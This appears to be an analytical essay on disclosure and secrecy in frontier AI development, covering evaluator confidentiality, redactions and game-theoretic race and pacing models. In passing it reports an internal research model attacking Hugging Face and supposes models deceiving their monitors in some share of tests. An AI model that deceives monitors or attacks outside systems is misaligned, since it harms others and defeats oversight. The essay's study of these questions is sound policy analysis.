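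To protect against leaks, the negotiators discussed letting the developer's staff watch evaluators as they worked and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while building a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

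These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can control a text through redactions without approving the whole of it. OpenAI's description doesn't fit its monitoring pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. They cause more trouble in AI evaluations because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, information that developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

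### Telling a real secret from a pretext

Breuer and colleagues note that firms may cite proprietary costs to hide other reasons for opposing transparency. A developer could have both kinds of reason for keeping its training data secret. Belfield accepts that a dataset rivals don't know about can give a company an advantage, but also mentions the allegation that disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and help its owners sue.

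An outsider can begin to judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret by asking what a rival could do with the information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models. About 50,000 people had access. A rival learns no training technique from this, so it would be hard to believe a developer that redacted a similar finding as a trade secret.

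The case for secrecy is also weak when rivals can already see the information. A developer may not want to reveal where its data centres are or how it powers them, but Belfield points out that satellites can often detect gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power station.

A developer's response to an offer of confidentiality helps show whether it is worried about rivals or the regulator. A developer that worries only about rivals should be willing to show a file to a regulator that keeps secrets well. If it still refuses, it may be more worried about the regulator. The refusal could also have an innocent explanation, such as a fear that hackers will break into the regulator's systems, but the developer could then offer to let officials read the file on its own premises.

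An evaluator who has seen the full report could count how many favourable and unfavourable findings the developer redacts. If the developer redacted 2 of 20 favourable findings and 12 of 20 unfavourable ones, concern for trade secrets would not explain the difference unless the unfavourable findings contained far more technical detail. The evaluator could publish these counts without revealing any trade secrets.

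A count of redactions would miss evidence that the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. Yet the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR tried to mark where such evidence informed its own conclusions, so readers can at least see which claims they can't check.

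### Ways to disclose less to rivals

Confidential filing is the simplest protection against rivals. Calder sends its training records to a government, which can use them to decide whether to act. The public has to trust the government as well as the developer, and may not even learn how the government assesses models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. The administration had reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for information.

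Every recipient of a developer's disclosures is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data on its systems in May. METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its own staff can see. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to particular people inside METR.

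A developer can also give different recipients different amounts of detail. Belfield suggests that a company publicly state whether its security is good enough and give the details to its government. Thieves then learn little, but the public doesn't see the evidence behind the company's statement. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, a developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed some of its own. Independent experts would also see that information and could partly stand in for the public, provided they were free to say when they disagreed with the government.

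Delaying publication can reduce what a developer loses by disclosing a technique. Suppose the technique earns the developer $20 million for every month that rivals lack it, and rivals would discover it after ten months anyway. Publishing immediately costs the developer $200 million, publishing after six months costs $80 million, and publishing after ten months costs nothing. Delay works well for methods, but a warning about a hazard is much less useful to customers who have already relied on the model for ten months. Developers could publish hazards at once and methods later, as long as they can describe the hazard without revealing the method.

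Combining several companies' results hides which company produced which result. If four developers' models deceive their monitors in 1 per cent of tests and a fifth developer's models do so in 16 per cent, a report that gives only the average of 4 per cent hides the company that customers most need to know about. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This may have made it easier for developers to take part, but it gave readers less basis for choosing between companies.

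A single company can instead combine its own results over time. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress without revealing how the company achieved it. But a base model hasn't yet had its later training, so the figure would not show a jump in hacking skill that came from reinforcement learning.

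Restrictions on evaluators protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. An evaluator who knows two companies may notice that one skips a precaution the other treats as routine, and a bar on working at both would prevent that. Barring whole organisations from working with both would also worsen the shortage of auditors. By mid-November, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar evidently didn't apply to organisations. A bar on individuals is easier to accept, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from taking a job with a rival as soon as the work ended. A waiting period would, although it might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

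In OpenAI's monitoring pilot, evaluators had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These rules make it harder to carry files away, but staff will probably be less willing to talk about problems if the escort also sits in on interviews.

A check reveals least when it returns only a yes or no. An inspector's software, running on a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed for reruns, could report whether Calder's training data included any of 500 listed papers on dangerous viruses. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA. A similar check might tell METR whether a new model can do more reasoning between written words than its predecessor, without revealing anything else about the design.

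Such an answer can mislead if the question is too narrow. Calder might pass the virus check despite having trained on a 501st paper that the check didn't cover, and the public would see only that it had passed. Asking more questions also reveals more to rivals, since the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The regulator would therefore have to limit how many questions an inspector may ask, which would make it harder to follow up a suspicious answer.

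## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

A yes-or-no check can protect Calder's training methods, but rivals can still learn something about its progress from almost anything it publishes. They can respond to that information without copying its methods. For example, a developer that learns it is nearly level with a competitor may cut its safety work to get ahead.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how teams respond to knowing a rival's progress. They found that the more teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger, a result they called surprising. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

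### How much safety the leader can afford

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

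A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning is therefore worth at most s − D to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if

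s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, and therefore s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives safety of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and it already has an expected payoff of 0.3 from losing. A lead of 0.05 gives safety of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Both teams would prefer the leader to be completely safe, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.1 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.05 to 0.5. But the runner-up could then win with safety of 0.94, so the leader doesn't take that risk.

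### How information changes the average risk

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and compared three cases. Teams know nobody's capability, including their own (no information), only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). When μ is high, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by cutting safety. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two teams.

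| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk of disaster: no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. But no disclosure law could create that situation. Calder tests its own checkpoints, so it has at least private information, and publication would move the race from private to public information. That change raises the risk in four rows of the table, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other.

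Under private information, the teams that take large risks are mostly weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. Under public information, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong teams, and these become rare more slowly. Publication helps in the fourth row because a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 or more can choose complete safety.

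Publication can matter less when there are more competitors. With five teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the risk is about 67 per cent whether information is private or public. Frontier AI has roughly five leading developers, so if these settings were realistic, the number of competitors would add far more risk than publication would.

### When luck can decide the race

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave a state whose score is higher by k a chance of winning equal to

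1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 in score wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart race less hard, because the one behind has little hope of catching up and the leader doesn't need to hurry. States that learn they are close cut back on safety, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness, m, is above 6. At that threshold, a state that is even with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent by cutting its safety by 0.1.

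When luck matters more, two states that know they are evenly matched also know they would gain little by cutting corners, so both act much more safely. A weak state that can't see its rival's progress changes its behaviour less, so the race is then more dangerous when states can't see each other's progress. If luck decides nearly everything, nobody cuts corners, whether or not they can see their rival's progress.

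Publication may do little extra harm even in a very decisive race. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, and for the same enmity and μ they give a risk of about 49 per cent whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States learned that it was behind in a close race and gave new priority to its own delayed satellite project. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept its true strength secret. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest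 that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up.

These cases illustrate the paper's model but don't test it, because the two races differed in much more than what each side knew. But the missile race shows how a false claim of progress can do harm. If Calder exaggerated its results, or its rivals believed a false rumour about them, those rivals might cut safety work to catch up with a lead that didn't exist. Auditing capability claims could prevent that.

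### Do these assumptions fit frontier developers?

Frontier developers have no agreed finishing line. They earn money from a series of models, and the company that comes second this spring may lead by autumn. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so the model cannot show how they would watch and respond to one another. Repeated observation can reverse the model's result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that mutual restraint between two firms with continuing profits is harder to sustain when each can hide its capability until deployment.

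The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer can do harm without winning, as happened when OpenAI's internal research model attacked Hugging Face. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's safety also affects the risk. Risk then rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care.

**A single prize.** Second place in the AI market can still be worth a lot, which lowers enmity and makes a close race less dangerous. Developers could also agree to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended the 2013 model by having every firm promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If firms promise half and value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity of 0.5 has the effect of 0.25, and a leader ahead by 0.05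 chooses safety of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The improvement is smaller if firms care less about the causes.

Safety work sometimes slows a developer down, as when Calder halts a run for four weeks to build safeguards. But some safety techniques also attract customers, and a developer that secures its servers may avoid a much longer interruption later. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) still assumes that safety always reduces speed, because its firms divide limited resources between the two.

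The model's predictions depend heavily on how much safety slows a team down. If complete safety slowed a team down only half as much as the model assumes, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader could be twice as safe. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. If complete safety slowed a team down only a tenth as much as the model assumes, the leader could be completely safe.

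Even without mandatory disclosure, rivals can test a new model on the day of its release, and developers advertise their best scores. In an online summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results yet still invest significantly in safety research, which the 2013 model would not predict. They attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop. Safety may also cost the companies less than the 2013 model assumes, or they may invest less in it than they would without competition.

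Rivals can't easily see a developer's progress since its last release. The models apply best to this hidden progress, which includes results such as Calder's on day 41. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) observes that AI research has become much more secretive, and suggests that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only government officials received the information.

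### Disclosing progress and disclosing safety

Publishing a developer's safety effort can have the opposite effect to publishing its capability. Suppose Calder leads by 0.05, enmity is 0.5 and everyone knows both figures. As before, Calder chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because it expects the runner-up to undercut anything higher.

Now suppose an auditor publicly confirms that the runner-up has committed to safety of 0.96 and can't lower it. Calder can then choose complete safety and still win, which raises its payoff from 0.1 to 1. The runner-up loses the race either way, but its payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.5 because Calder's victory is now safe. The runner-up would therefore gain by volunteering for the audit.

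Calder could also commit first by publicly locking in complete safety. The runner-up would then win with safety just under 0.95, and Calder would get about 0.475, which is much better than winning with safety of 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such commitments, but these results follow from their payoffs. The benefit disappears at enmity of 1, when a team gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.

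These commitments work only if the developer can't go back on them. The runner-up would win if it could secretly cut its safety from 0.96 to 0.94 after Calder had chosen complete safety. A safety-effort figure in a release report therefore does little to reassure rivals about the next model. They would learn more from an evaluator who could confirm that safeguards were still in place during training, or from evidence of safety work the developer had already finished.

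Safety disclosures can also reveal a developer's progress. If Calder announces that it is halting its run for four weeks, rivals learn that they have four weeks to catch up and may guess that the model has become dangerous. If Calder published the length of the halt only after it ended, rivals would still learn that it had taken the time to build safeguards, but too late to exploit the delay.

Disclosure may also show that a developer has been careless. If a rival had assumed that Calder was spending four weeks on its safeguards and then learned that it had spent none, the rival might cut its own work on safeguards.

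### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's choices. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

The participants played in pairs, each acting as a technology company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and they split the prize if they tied.

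A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even at 90 per cent, players had a strong reason to take some risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, the extra half-step would win the whole prize, and that player would expect about 99 units. But if both chose Unsafe every time, each would expect about 7 units.

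Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose it 64 per cent of the time.

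The main findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after these predictions failed. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when their opponent had just chosen it. The link was weaker (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being riskier overall than others.

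The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gives the paper its title. After a round where both players chose Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result had a p-value of 0.048 in one analysis and 0.113 in another that left out the player's first choice. After a round where a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

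The experiment can't show whether hiding progress would have led players to make safer choices, because everyone always saw both companies' steps, choices and accumulated risk. A useful follow-up would show some pairs of players only their rival's progress and others only their rival's safety choices. This would require changing the game, because a player who sees a rival move 1.5 steps knows that the rival chose Unsafe.

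It is also unclear how far the results apply to developers. The players were risking a few pounds of their own winnings, while a developer's managers risk other people's safety and answer to a board. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models as players and found that the models show "extreme policies", in the words of its full title, so they look like a poor substitute for human players in such tests.

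### What to expect from publishing a training run's progress

In the models, the effect of an announcement depends on what it reveals about the gap between developers. Suppose everyone believes that Calder leads by 0.05, and the hacking result on day 41 shows that its lead is 0.3. With enmity of 0.5, Calder can raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.6. But if everyone believes that Calder is 0.3 behind, and the same result shows that the gap is only 0.05, the leader cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.1. A rule requiring Calder to publish such results during training would therefore make some races safer and others more dangerous.

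The models can't establish which effect would be more common in practice. Nobody knows how to convert a hacking score into a lead of 0.05 or 0.3, or how to measure how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

The American laws now in force or about to take effect probably add little to what developers know about their rivals' capabilities, because the public reports they require are due at release, when rivals can test the model themselves. A duty to publish results throughout training would reveal more, and the danger would be greatest if the leading developers were close in capability and expected the next model to decide who wins the market.

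Both models concern what rivals know, so a confidential report to a regulator on day 41 would leave the race unchanged as long as it didn't leak.

A public warning necessarily reveals some capability. If Calder states that its model has crossed the company's warning level for hacking, customers learn about a hazard, and rivals learn that Calder has a stronger model. Calder could publish an auditor's confirmation of its safeguards at the same time, so that rivals don't conclude it got ahead by skipping them. In the laboratory race, players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice, so a rival that wrongly suspected Calder of skipping safeguards might skip its own.

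## When mutual observation supports restraint, and when it supports collusion

Calder and its rivals will compete over many models, so each can hold back on condition that the others do too. In a single race, a developer that slows down for safety loses ground and gets nothing in return. If the same companies expect to compete for years, a developer that races today can expect its rivals to race tomorrow, which may restrain it. This threat works only if rivals find out in time that a developer is racing. Companies that want to keep prices high rely on the same kind of threat, so information that helps developers coordinate on safety may also help them collude on prices.

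### How soon a rival must find out

Suppose Calder and Marlow, another hypothetical developer, agree to halt training whenever a model crosses a danger level, until they have built safeguards for it. In any month, each earns R = 3 if both keep the agreement and P = 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns T = 5 and the other earns nothing. If the agreement lasted only one month, each would earn more by racing, whatever the other did, so both would race and earn 1.

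Now let the months continue indefinitely, and let each developer threaten to race for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. Keeping the agreement is worth

R + dR + d²R + ... = R/(1 − d).

A developer that cheats earns T a month for the k months before the other finds out and responds, and P a month after that. Cheating is therefore worth

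(T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k)/(1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R ≥ T − d^k × (T − P), and therefore d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, the condition holds when detection takes at most about six and a half months.

| Months before the rival responds | Total value of cheating | Total value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
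| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 30 |

A yearly audit is too slow, because Calder could start cheating the day after the auditor left. A quarterly report is fast enough, though only just if Marlow needs another three months to check it and respond.

The deadline depends heavily on d, which reflects both how much a company discounts future money and the chance that the rivalry ends for some other reason. If Calder discounts money by 1 per cent a month and sees a 9 per cent monthly chance that a third company makes the contest irrelevant, d is about 0.9. A payoff a year away then counts for only 28 per cent of its value, which would be very steep discounting for a company if impatience were the only cause. Without the chance of a third company, d would be 0.99 and the deadline would be almost six years. A larger gain from cheating shortens the deadline. If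 being the only one to cheat earned 9 a month instead of 5, Marlow would have to respond within 2.7 months, and a quarterly report would be too slow.

Reports can also miss cheating, but if each quarterly report has the same independent chance of exposing it, the agreement holds as long as that chance is at least 37 per cent. Under a threat to race forever, a single false alarm would end the agreement permanently. A shorter threat can also work. With reliable quarterly reports, about four and a half months of racing would be enough to deter cheating, and both developers could then return to restraint.

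Mutual restraint fails if one developer can gain a decisive lead before the other finds out. Suppose two months of secret training would give Calder a lead that settles the market, and Marlow learns of it only in the third month. By then, Marlow can no longer deter Calder by threatening to retaliate. Restraint also fails if both developers know when the agreement ends. Neither can punish cheating in the final month, so both race then. Because they will race in the final month whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

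A larger group makes restraint harder too. With five developers, one that cheats can take customers from the other four, who then have to agree on who cheated and how to respond.

Even perfect observation makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If Calder expects Marlow to race whatever happens, Calder does best to race as well, and both can keep racing while observing each other.

### Pacing agreements in theory

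Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In one model, two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling. A firm that reaches the ceiling can stop there because it knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

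Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first now loses ground while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is too long, racing until the disaster happens is one of the stable outcomes. If it is short enough, both firms always stop, and their average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks to zero as the delay does.

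In the paper's numerical example, endless racing becomes stable only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. The danger in that example is so great that two racing firms would survive for only one period on average, which makes racing so unattractive that delay does little harm.

This changes if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. With the same numbers, two willing firms can still agree to stop together at the outset if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. Below 0.6, restraint becomes possible again. Faster news does harm at first because a firm loses little by waiting, so each prefers to carry on until it has seen the other stop. Once news is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will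 soon follow.

This pattern appears in the example only when each firm thinks there is a roughly 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing. It is a reason for caution about partial transparency between companies that barely trust each other, but a weak argument against transparency elsewhere.

A developer that stops can usually start again, which the first model rules out. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows it. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g.

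In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs) is a constant, h, whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger. If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between these two limits, both are stable. One of the paper's illustrations uses g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which makes the limits 0.5 and 1.

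Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new model stays inside the company for a time L, and that the rival learns of it only on release. A firm can race unseen for that long and build up a lead of (1 − g) × L. The rival races once it finds out, but if both run at full speed it never closes the gap. With a constant hazard, the condition for pacing has the same form as the one for Calder and Marlow:

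e^(−aL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where a = r − α + βg + h.

Here r is the discount rate, T = 1/a is the value of racing against a rival that never reacts, R = 1/(r − g(α − β)) is the value of pacing, and P = 1/(r − α + β + h) is the value of racing when the rival also races. The table shows the longest delay that pacing can survive when r is 3.

| Hazard above the safe level | Longest delay before the rival sees a new model |
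|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives any delay |

If the unit of time were a year, 0.27 would be about three months, but nobody has fitted the model to real companies. In the model, the permissible delay grows quickly with the danger, because a firm that fears the consequences of its own secret racing needs less monitoring.

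Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay. The evaluator would have to be free to tell rivals promptly whether a developer had kept to its pace. Such a report would be narrower and more urgent than a risk assessment.

The content of the report also matters. News that Marlow kept the agreed pace supports restraint, but news that Marlow is now two weeks behind may undermine it, as in the single-race models.

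The version with delay assumes that a model creates no danger until the company releases it, which fits the industry badly. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a secret race can endanger outsiders long before anyone could detect it from a product launch.

### Why the reporting interval may have to shrink

The permissible delay can also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop advancing their capabilities but keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumes can advance faster in the second year of the pause than in the first.

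In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. A shorter catch-up time gives the other country less time to discover a breach and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, and monitoring begins to cost more than the agreement is worth. (The similarity between 6.9 months and the six and a half months in the Calder example is a coincidence.) Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement. If both countries also carried out matching, verified safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5.

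Deterring rivals of similar strength takes more monitoring. If the country behind had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading AI companies are probably closer to this case than to the main example. The payoffs and dates are assumptions, so the exact number of months means little. But quarterly reporting that is fast enough when an agreement starts could well be too slow two years later, so a sensible agreement would shorten the interval as computing power grows.

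### An audit that leaves speed alone

The White House Accord commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan (2026) applied a related model to the Accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and concluded that it would not slow the race.

In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. The starting numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies racing at full speed use half of their computing power for capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06 per cent. The same progress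 would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 per cent.

Gan explains this gap through what a company requires before it accepts another month of delay. Under a common rule, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

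N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's value. The first term is three times 0.25 per cent because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The second term is what each company expects to gain by beating the others.

The Accord's audits change neither term. They could make companies put more effort into safety, so Gan raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent, but companies also raced harder and put the remaining 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe was 4 per cent.

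Restraint by one company achieved little in the model. When one company alone adopted the 0.06 per cent share, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe was still 57 per cent.

The conclusion about the Accord is partly built into the model. Each company picks a constant share and can't change it in response to what it learns about the others, so conditional restraint is impossible however good the audits are. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results. The model therefore can't show what would happen if auditors reported each company's speed to the others. Gan does make a good case that auditing safety work is a poor substitute for reporting speed, since the Accord doesn't require anyone to report on speed or even to publish the audits.

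Gan also considers complete openness. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work private. The findings would also reach foreign rivals and thieves.

### Rivals as inspectors

Calder's auditor may go easy on it to keep the contract, but Marlow would be glad to catch Calder cheating. Marlow's engineers also know where a developer would hide a training run. But they could copy what they saw, or exaggerate a fault to win customers. If the two companies inspect each other, they might also both be lenient.

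In their 2025 exchange of safety tests, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of these problems by testing only each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own models refused far fewer and made more mistakes. Both companies published unflattering findings about themselves and each other, which is some evidence against mutual leniency.

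But the companies couldn't use such an exchange to police a pacing agreement, because neither saw the other's unreleased models or training runs, and neither had to repeat the exercise. If Calder had raced in secret for six months, a test of the model it already sold would not have revealed this.

The American nuclear industry went much further. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators and visit each plant about every two years. INPO later began grading plants from 1 to 5 and announcing the grades privately to the assembled chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

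*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the nuclear industry's system of mutual observation. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all reactors, which gave each operator a reason to care about the worst plant in the country.

Safety improved in the following decades. The average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year around 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. This decline doesn't show how much INPO contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience and replaced equipment.

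Individual cases suggest that peer pressure worked best with a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987, the Commission shut the plant after learning that control room staff slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the owner's top executives soon left. Peer inspection also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the Commission had stopped the damage over the preceding years.

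The nuclear operators of 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. Some reactors later passed to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at those plants, and by some measures it improved. So competition doesn't necessarily ruin a system of peer inspection. But inspecting another company's reactor can't help an operator make better electricity, whereas Marlow could use what its inspectors learned at Calder to build a better product.

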